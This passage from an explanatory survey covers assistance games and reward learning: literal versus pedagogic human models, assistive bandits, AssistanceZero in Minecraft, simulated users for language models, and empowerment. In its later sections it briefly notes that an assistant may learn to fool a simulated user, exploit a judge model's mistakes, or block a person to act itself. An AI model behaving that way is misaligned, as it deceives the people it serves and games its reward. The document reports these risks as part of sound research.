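so the robot does it. The robot is trying to maximise her true reward throughout. Its mistake is to take the second theory too seriously, and her behaviour alone can't correct it, because both theories predict that she will pursue the new thing once the robot has persuaded her.

### Mistaking a demonstration for a lesson

The human model also has to specify whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* examines what happens when a pragmatic robot, which interprets a person's actions as lessons, works with someone who isn't teaching, and when a literal robot works with someone who is.

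In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both use the pavement. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a literal robot that sees someone on the pavement still gives grass a 1/3 chance of being allowed, while a pragmatic robot gives it no chance.

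To see what this costs, suppose that taking a short cut across the grass is worth 4 if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and that staying on the pavement is worth 0. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot takes the short cut, because 4/3 − 2/3 is positive, and the pragmatic robot doesn't. The average results are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.5 | 1 |
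| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot does best with a teacher and worst with someone who is only walking. Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where the person and the robot share a reward. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pragmatic robot's policy is a best response to a pedagogic person, so with her it does at least as well as the literal robot.
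2. A pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, so with that robot she does at least as well as a literal person. She need not teach perfectly, as long as teaching doesn't make things worse.
3. The literal robot's policy is a best response to a literal person, so with her it does at least as well as the pragmatic robot.

In the grass example, the pragmatic robot earns more on average if over half of the people it meets are teachers, so the theorem doesn't prove that designers should always build literal robots. The case for literal robots depends more on Milli and Dragan's results with data from real people.

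The robots learned from routes people took in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, in which some people were just doing the task and others were teaching a partner. Each robot had to work out which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, pragmatic robots learning from people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than literal robots learning from people who were teaching. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one when simulated teachers followed the model exactly.

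Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

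A more accurate human model seems the obvious remedy, but it didn't help. A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either did alone, yet a robot that used the mixture inferred the safe colours no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring preferences. Their example, put in terms of drinks, has nine observations:

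| Drink wanted | Left cupboard | Fridge | Right cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Improving one part of a human model can make a robot worse at inferring what people want if another part is still wrong. Suppose six of nine people want tea and three want coffee, and a third of each group goes to the fridge. A robot guesses what someone at the fridge wants, starting from the wrong assumption that coffee and tea are equally likely. With a model that has the right frequencies, the robot still gives them equal chances. With a model that wrongly has two thirds of tea drinkers going to the fridge, the robot predicts actions less well but gives tea a probability of 2/3. This is correct, because two of the three people at the fridge want tea. The second model does better because its error happens to cancel the error in the robot's starting assumption.

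### People who are still finding out what they like

IRL and the standard assistance game also assume that the person knows her own reward function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A **multi-armed bandit** is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has to balance trying new options against sticking with good ones.

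Suppose a robot orders a woman's lunch from a new restaurant every day. Each round has three steps:

1. She asks for a dish, based on the lunches she has had so far.
2. The robot orders that dish or a different one.
3. She eats it and finds out how much she likes it. The robot sees only what she asks for next.

If she already knew what she liked and asked for her favourite most often, the robot could do well by ordering whatever she had requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret would stay finite however many lunches it ordered.

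The same robot can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that she enjoys the soup half the time. The curry is new to her, and she would enjoy it 70% of the time. If she judges dishes by their average so far, there is a 30% chance that her first curry is bad and she goes back to soup. The robot sees her asking for soup and keeps ordering it, so neither of them discovers that curry is better. More data makes the problem worse, because each request makes the robot more confident that she prefers soup. An error model that treats mistakes as random noise around a known preference can't represent someone who is still learning her preferences.

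A robot that accounts for her learning can prevent this. If she most often asks for the dish with the best average so far, the robot can order every dish again from time to time, at a rate that falls towards zero, and otherwise order her most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of lunches at which she gets a worse dish then approaches zero. In a version where the robot could either choose for her or let her choose, trained robots learned a similar approach. They tried the options for her, watched what she chose, and then settled on her apparent favourite.

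Someone who learns well alone may be harder to help. Consider a person who asks for the same dish again if she liked it and picks another at random if she didn't. If she chooses alone between a dish she likes 90% of the time and one she likes 50% of the time, she will eat the worse dish at a sixth of her lunches in the long run. But a robot helping her can tell from each request whether she liked her last meal, so it can do as well as if it observed her enjoyment directly. A more careful learner who keeps track of averages may make the same request after a good lunch as after a bad one, so the robot learns much less from her requests.

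Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four options and trained robots to help several kinds of learner. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with no help:

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows what is best |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats what she liked, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
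| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal solo strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot had the right model, the person who repeats what she liked had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help because the robot was imperfectly trained, since it could always have just done what she asked. When the robot assumed that people already knew their preferences, four of the five learners did worse than with no help.

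A wrong model of learning was usually better than none, but it could still do harm. The person who usually picked the option with the best average so far benefited only from a robot with exactly the right model of her.

That people who reveal more are easier to help is the least surprising of these results. The curry example matters more because it shows that a robot can stop someone from finding out what she wants. But the setting is extremely simple. No real people took part, and nothing in the environment changed except what the simulated person knew. The robots were neural networks trained by trial and error against simulated learners, so the results don't show how to build a model of human learning into a practical assistant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies how to infer the reward function itself from someone who is still learning, which the bandit work did not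 address, and it makes weaker assumptions about how she learns.

### Learning the biases as well

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a robot can't learn people's biases from their behaviour alone. If the robot is to learn these biases instead of having a designer write them down, each method needs something besides behaviour.

One option is to watch people in tasks where the reward is already known. If a driver trying to avoid obstacles keeps clipping them on the left, the robot can learn that this is a mistake and allow for it elsewhere. In 2019, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network in this way to imitate the demonstrator's planning, then used it to infer unknown rewards. They also tried a version without known rewards, which started with a near-optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that the approach ran into significant practical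 difficulties.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer reward directly from behaviour, using tasks with known rewards, without describing the planner. This avoids choosing a particular theory of human error. But someone still has to say what people wanted in the training tasks, and the method has to assume that people make similar mistakes in new ones. If an irrelevant number affects people more when they buy chocolate than when they buy wine, a robot trained on chocolate purchases will overcorrect for wine.

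Another option is to infer the biases during the task. De Peuter and Kaski developed an assistant that advises a person but leaves the decisions to her, and she may reject good advice because of a bias. The assistant keeps beliefs about both her biases and her reward, and updates them as she responds. This approach fits into an assistance game because the bias is one more thing about the person that the robot can't see. But the designer has to list the possible biases, and the assistant will mistake any bias not on the list for a preference.

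The robot could also use more kinds of human input, such as corrections, comparisons and plain statements, because people don't make the same mistakes in all of them. Skalse and Abate recommend combining IRL with other data, examining the learned reward carefully, and planning cautiously in case it is wrong.

Suppose the robot asks the coffee drinker at breakfast whether she would like decaf that evening, and she says yes. In the evening, she asks for coffee. Hyperbolic discounting explains both answers, because the pleasure of the coffee counts for more when it is minutes away. But she might have said yes to sound sensible, or changed her mind. To serve the decaf, the robot has to assume that what she says in advance is a better guide to what she wants than what she asks for in the moment. Many people would accept that assumption about coffee before bed, but fewer would want a robot to apply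 it to a second glass of champagne at their own wedding.

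## Whether assistance games can be solved and used

After choosing a human model, a designer still has to work out what the assistant should do. An IRL robot can plan for a single estimated reward, but an assistant has to plan for every belief about θ that it might come to hold. For a long time, this limited assistance games to toy problems.

### Why planning over beliefs is expensive

An assistant's plan specifies what to do now and what to do after each possible action by the person. In the sandwich-or-soup game, where each player has four actions, the robot has four one-step plans. A two-step plan combines one of the robot's four actions with a one-step plan for each of the person's four possible actions, so there are 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-step plans, and there are more than 4 trillion three-step plans.

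The imaginary coordinator that reduces the game to a POMDP has even more plans to choose from. Its 64 possible instructions give about a billion two-step plans and about 10³⁸ three-step plans.

A solver can discard most plans. For each plan, it records the expected reward for every combination of state and θ. The plan's value under any belief is the average of those numbers, weighted by the belief, so the solver can drop every plan that isn't the best under some belief. It starts from the last step of the game and builds longer plans only from the shorter ones it has kept. But each extra step still multiplies the number of plans it has to check.

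Malik and colleagues made this much faster by working out the person's best response to each robot plan σ, instead of searching through her rules:

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(s′, σ after aᴴ)

Here s includes θ, the maximum is over her actions aᴴ, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. "σ after aᴴ" is the rest of the robot's plan once she has taken that action. The standard method assumes that she never makes mistakes, but the solver can also handle a Boltzmann-rational person if it replaces the maximum with an average over her likely choices.

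With two ingredients, the two solvers took this long to find the robot's best policy:

| Possible recipes | Standard solver | Malik and colleagues' solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard solver hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

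Malik and colleagues also used their solver to compare assistance games with what they call IRL. The optimal pair of policies always produced the right dish, whereas the IRL pair failed up to half the time. In the optimal pair, someone who wants a sandwich may do nothing on her first turn, because preparing an ingredient that both dishes need could confuse the robot. But the robot in their IRL pair acts while it learns, so it is solving an assistance POMDP. The comparison measures the value of teaching and doesn't test whether learning should finish before acting begins.

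### Training an assistant by practice

Solvers like these list every possible θ, which is feasible for six recipes but not for most things people want. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) instead trained two neural networks to play the game. The networks moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing ten objects of two kinds. One stood in for the person and was given the kind to collect. The other was the assistant, which couldn't receive messages and had to learn the kind from how the first player moved. Both players gained 1 point for each correct object and lost 1 for each wrong one.

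The networks developed ways to communicate that nobody had designed. When the stand-in lost points for moving, the pair earned an average of 3.6 points, 3.2 of them from the assistant, compared with 1.2 for a stand-in working alone. In another version, each player could see only the squares next to it. An assistant that was unsure about an object learned to move into the stand-in's view, which worked as a question, and the stand-in then took a step closer only if the object was worth collecting.

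Ten people then took the stand-in's place in a version with lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistants collected the wrong fruit in 12% of the games. In the other games, people averaged 4.7 points, about the same as the stand-in's 4.6, so the assistants could coordinate with people but sometimes inferred the wrong preference.

Woodward and colleagues say the problem arose because each assistant had adapted to its training partner. For example, pairs from different training runs had different habits about which way to step first. This is a practical case of two players using different codes. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many partners.

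### A Minecraft game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with goals closer in complexity to real ones. In their Minecraft game, a person sees the plan of a house and builds it with an assistant that can't see the plan. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations and ten types of block, counting air. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The assistant can dig a foundation with little information about the plan, but it needs much more to add decorations.

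With more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, the assistant can't keep a separate probability for each. But the reward is a sum over individual blocks, so the assistant can estimate an action's reward using only the probability of each block type at each location, which is 11,000 numbers in total. If the assistant gives stone a probability of 70% at some empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant should do something else until it knows more.

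Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, which left the assistant with an assistance POMDP. They tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in response to reward. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it barely helped when it couldn't. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward also depended on what the simulated person did, which made it harder for PPO to detect the effect of its own actions.

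Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, did much better with the same simulated person on houses it had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One adjustment to PPO was to reward the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from doing something in order to do it itself.

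### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible moves before choosing one. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it knows what each move leads to. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor what reward an action will earn. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs, called heads:

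- The policy head suggests which actions are worth considering.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head predicts which type of block the plan has at each location.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

Before each action, the assistant runs many simulations. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, because the simulated futures branch like a tree. Each simulation has five steps:

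1. Choose an assistant action that looks good or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. Draw an action for the person from the human-action head, and work out the resulting state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, then use the value head to estimate the remaining reward.
5. Use the result to update the estimated value of every action along the way.

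The assistant then favours the action that it simulated most often.

The network predicts the house plan again after each simulated action, so the search accounts for what the assistant may learn later. For example, if the simulated person breaks the top block of a wall, the assistant's prediction of the wall's height changes within the simulation. A planner that receives a finished reward estimate can't account for later learning.

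However, AssistanceZero still trains prediction separately from action, as the two-step design does. Its four heads share most of the network, but each has its own training objective. The reward-parameter head learns to predict the true plan from the history of the game, whatever action the assistant then chooses. Laidlaw and colleagues separated prediction from action because they believed PPO had failed by trying to learn both from one noisy signal. Defenders of IRL value being able to train the learning half of a system separately, and AssistanceZero shows that this is possible in an assistant that still plans for future learning.

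In one further test, the assistant contributed nothing to the house when it had no memory of earlier actions, which are its only evidence about the plan. In another, the trained assistant did just as well without tree search, choosing actions directly from the policy head. The search improved what the network learned, but a finished assistant can run without that extra computation.

### Choosing the simulated person

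To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person who behaved like a real one. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human assistant, and compared eight models of human behavior with the recordings. The table shows four of the models. A model's prediction error is higher when it assigns lower probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
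|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking with some randomness (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking with tree search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model approximates a Boltzmann-rational person, the usual assumption in IRL, and it was by far the worst predictor. Both reward-seeking models also built much faster than people do, and assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with the other models. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it built much more slowly than a person. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, which looks for actions that earn reward and that a person might plausibly take.

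They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like a language model. That assistant first learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. This imitation stage, called supervised fine-tuning, is the first stage of a typical RLHF pipeline. The simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

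In a study with 16 people, each participant built a house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human assistant. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections.

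These results are the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a complex setting. But they don't show that assistance games beat IRL, because none of the assistants watched a person build, inferred a reward and then optimised it. There was also no full RLHF baseline, which would have been hard to train because over half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step left is better than a step up. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation.

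Minecraft is also a convenient domain. The reward can be calculated block by block, and the designers could train the goal predictor on a collection of real house plans. It would be much harder to collect examples of everything someone might want from a business plan, or to score the plan one piece at a time.

### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee that it will find a good policy. At the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for their repeated game, in which each round has one action and one reply and θ can change between rounds. They measure performance by **assistance regret**:

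regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have had the highest total reward in hindsight. The algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e, the limit for efficient algorithms. Ignoring smaller factors, their regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). The bound on average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that lets the person tell the assistant to change its policy, regret grows no faster than √T, and halving the bound on the average takes only four times as many rounds.

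The algorithms work because of diminishing returns. An assistant's policy in this game lists one reply for each action the person can take, and she picks the action whose reply suits her best. Suppose she can press one of several buttons and is equally likely to want coffee, tea or juice. Assigning coffee to the first button satisfies her a third of the time. Assigning tea to the second raises this to two thirds, but assigning coffee again to a third adds nothing. Mathematicians call functions with diminishing returns **submodular**, and for many of them efficient methods can achieve at least a known fraction of the best value.

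The person's algorithm uses her past preferences to calculate a good pair of policies, follows her policy from that pair, and rarely switches to another pair. The assistant runs a separate learning process for each of her actions and finds out by trial and error which reply earns the most. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the players do well together if she is steady and the assistant adapts quickly.

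The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts, so the assistant's actions can't change what the person wants. Both players must have a finite number of actions, and the person must follow an algorithm too. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which removes much of the difficulty of the standard game. The guarantee doesn't cover long tasks with a single hidden goal, such as building a house.

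### An assistance game for language models

RLHF avoids most of this work. Like other reward learning methods, it separates estimating the reward from optimising it, so the developer doesn't have to model how a user will respond to the assistant or compute a plan that accounts for what the assistant might learn about her.

Standard RLHF also judges one reply at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages a model from asking clarifying questions, whose benefits appear only later in the conversation. They sketch an assistance game that could replace it:

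- The players' actions are their messages, and the state is the conversation so far.
- θ is a written description of a task, which the assistant can't see.
- A language model plays a user who wants that task done.
- Another language model reads the description and judges whether the conversation achieved it.

In a coding version, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from both the assistant and the simulated user. If a bug would make the code fail a hidden test, the assistant has a reason to find it even though the user wouldn't notice it. But a judge model can make mistakes too, and an assistant trained against it may learn to exploit them.

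Recent projects have built parts of this design. *UserRL* (2025) trains language-model agents through whole conversations with simulated users in various practice environments. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user rates every reply, and the assistant learns to maximise its average rating over the conversation. This gives the assistant a reason to plan ahead, but it is still learning to win approval, so training would reward it for fooling the user.

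Training on whole conversations doesn't always work better than training on single replies, either. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares the two using the same judges and scoring rules. Whole-conversation training consistently matched or beat single-reply training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. Single-reply training has the advantage of using real conversations up to the reply in question, whereas a simulated user has to generate every user message after the first.

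Asking an ordinary chatbot to play the user works poorly. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models that are better assistants are worse at simulating users. Assistants learn to write complete, well-organised messages, while real users put in less effort and refine their requests as they go. With simulated users trained specifically to imitate real ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4% on coding and maths conversations, down from 74.6%. As in Minecraft, progress seems to depend at least as much on the model of the human as on the training algorithm.

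### Whether the theory has been worth it

In 2026, Chan, who led the work on the assistive bandit, judged that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. Developers had instead settled on RLHF, which has no person acting alongside the AI and does not explicitly model a person's uncertainty about what she wants. Chan also thinks theories of reward learning, including assistance games, were not very fruitful and that researchers had good reason to largely abandon them.

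The first criticism fairly describes the years up to 2022, but AssistanceZero weakens it. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that real people found helpful in a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have also used the framework to help a language model decide when to ask a question. Both are research prototypes, however, and neither shows that the approach would work at the scale at which companies train their main models.

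The second criticism is harder to answer. The ICML theorems settle a mathematical question, but a developer would learn little from them about how to build a better chatbot. But developers who train models on whole conversations now face the problems the theory described years earlier, such as how to simulate a user and what to reward apart from approval. The theory seems to have been more useful for identifying these problems than for solving them.

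### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant can also avoid the difficulty of inferring rewards by trying to increase the person's **empowerment**, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens. If her actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach. Someone who can reach four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal mistakenly opens door B. Door A is too small for her, and door D leads to the same place as C. An empowering robot opens both B and C because this gives her the most places to go, and she can choose between them.

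They tested the idea in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person and only the assistant could move them. The comparison assistant inferred her goal from her movements, using different lists of candidate goals:

| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
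| Infers goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inference was best when the list was short and correct. With the other lists, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of her goal. She then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. This is partly a weakness of the comparison method, since an assistant with a better human model could infer from her waiting that the block was in the way. But Du and colleagues show that an assistant using empowerment avoids this failure without having to infer why she has stopped. In a separate study, real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft also succeeded more often with an assistant that used a simplified measure of empowerment and had learned to keep the craft stable.

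Empowerment is hard to calculate in larger environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that is easier to learn from data. It measures how much the person's current action reveals about later states, based on how she actually behaves rather than on everything she could do. The method outperformed earlier empowerment methods in grid worlds and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game.

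Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, increasing this kind of empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is reasonable for someone who might be going anywhere in a building, but not for someone on a diet, who may be glad that the biscuits are hard to reach. An assistant that increases empowerment therefore doesn't have to infer a particular person's reward, but it relies on a general assumption about people's rewards.

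*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants. These assistants often begin a long block of code well but then guess wrongly what the programmer intends. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. For each example in a collection of existing programs, a language model estimates how likely each continuation is. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

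Suppose the threshold is 80%, roughly the value used in the main simulations. If the next three words of a program have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 60%, the first two together have a probability of about 86% and all three about 51%, so the assistant learns to suggest two words and stop. The training needs no ratings from people and no estimate of what the programmer wants.

On competitive programming problems, a simulated programmer's success rate averaged 192% higher with Empower than with a fine-tuned baseline. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred Empower to an untrained assistant whose suggestions had a maximum length. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the code they had accepted from Empower. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer from it despite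 the higher acceptance rate, about 17 each compared with 21. Participants seem to have valued fewer interruptions as well as better suggestions.

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, with empowerment replacing the unknown reward. In Alice's kitchen, an assistant with this objective would probably make the crust, which is useful for every pie, and leave the filling to her. That would work well if she came home in time to finish the pie, but if she needed it ready when she arrived, the assistant would have to infer which filling she wanted.
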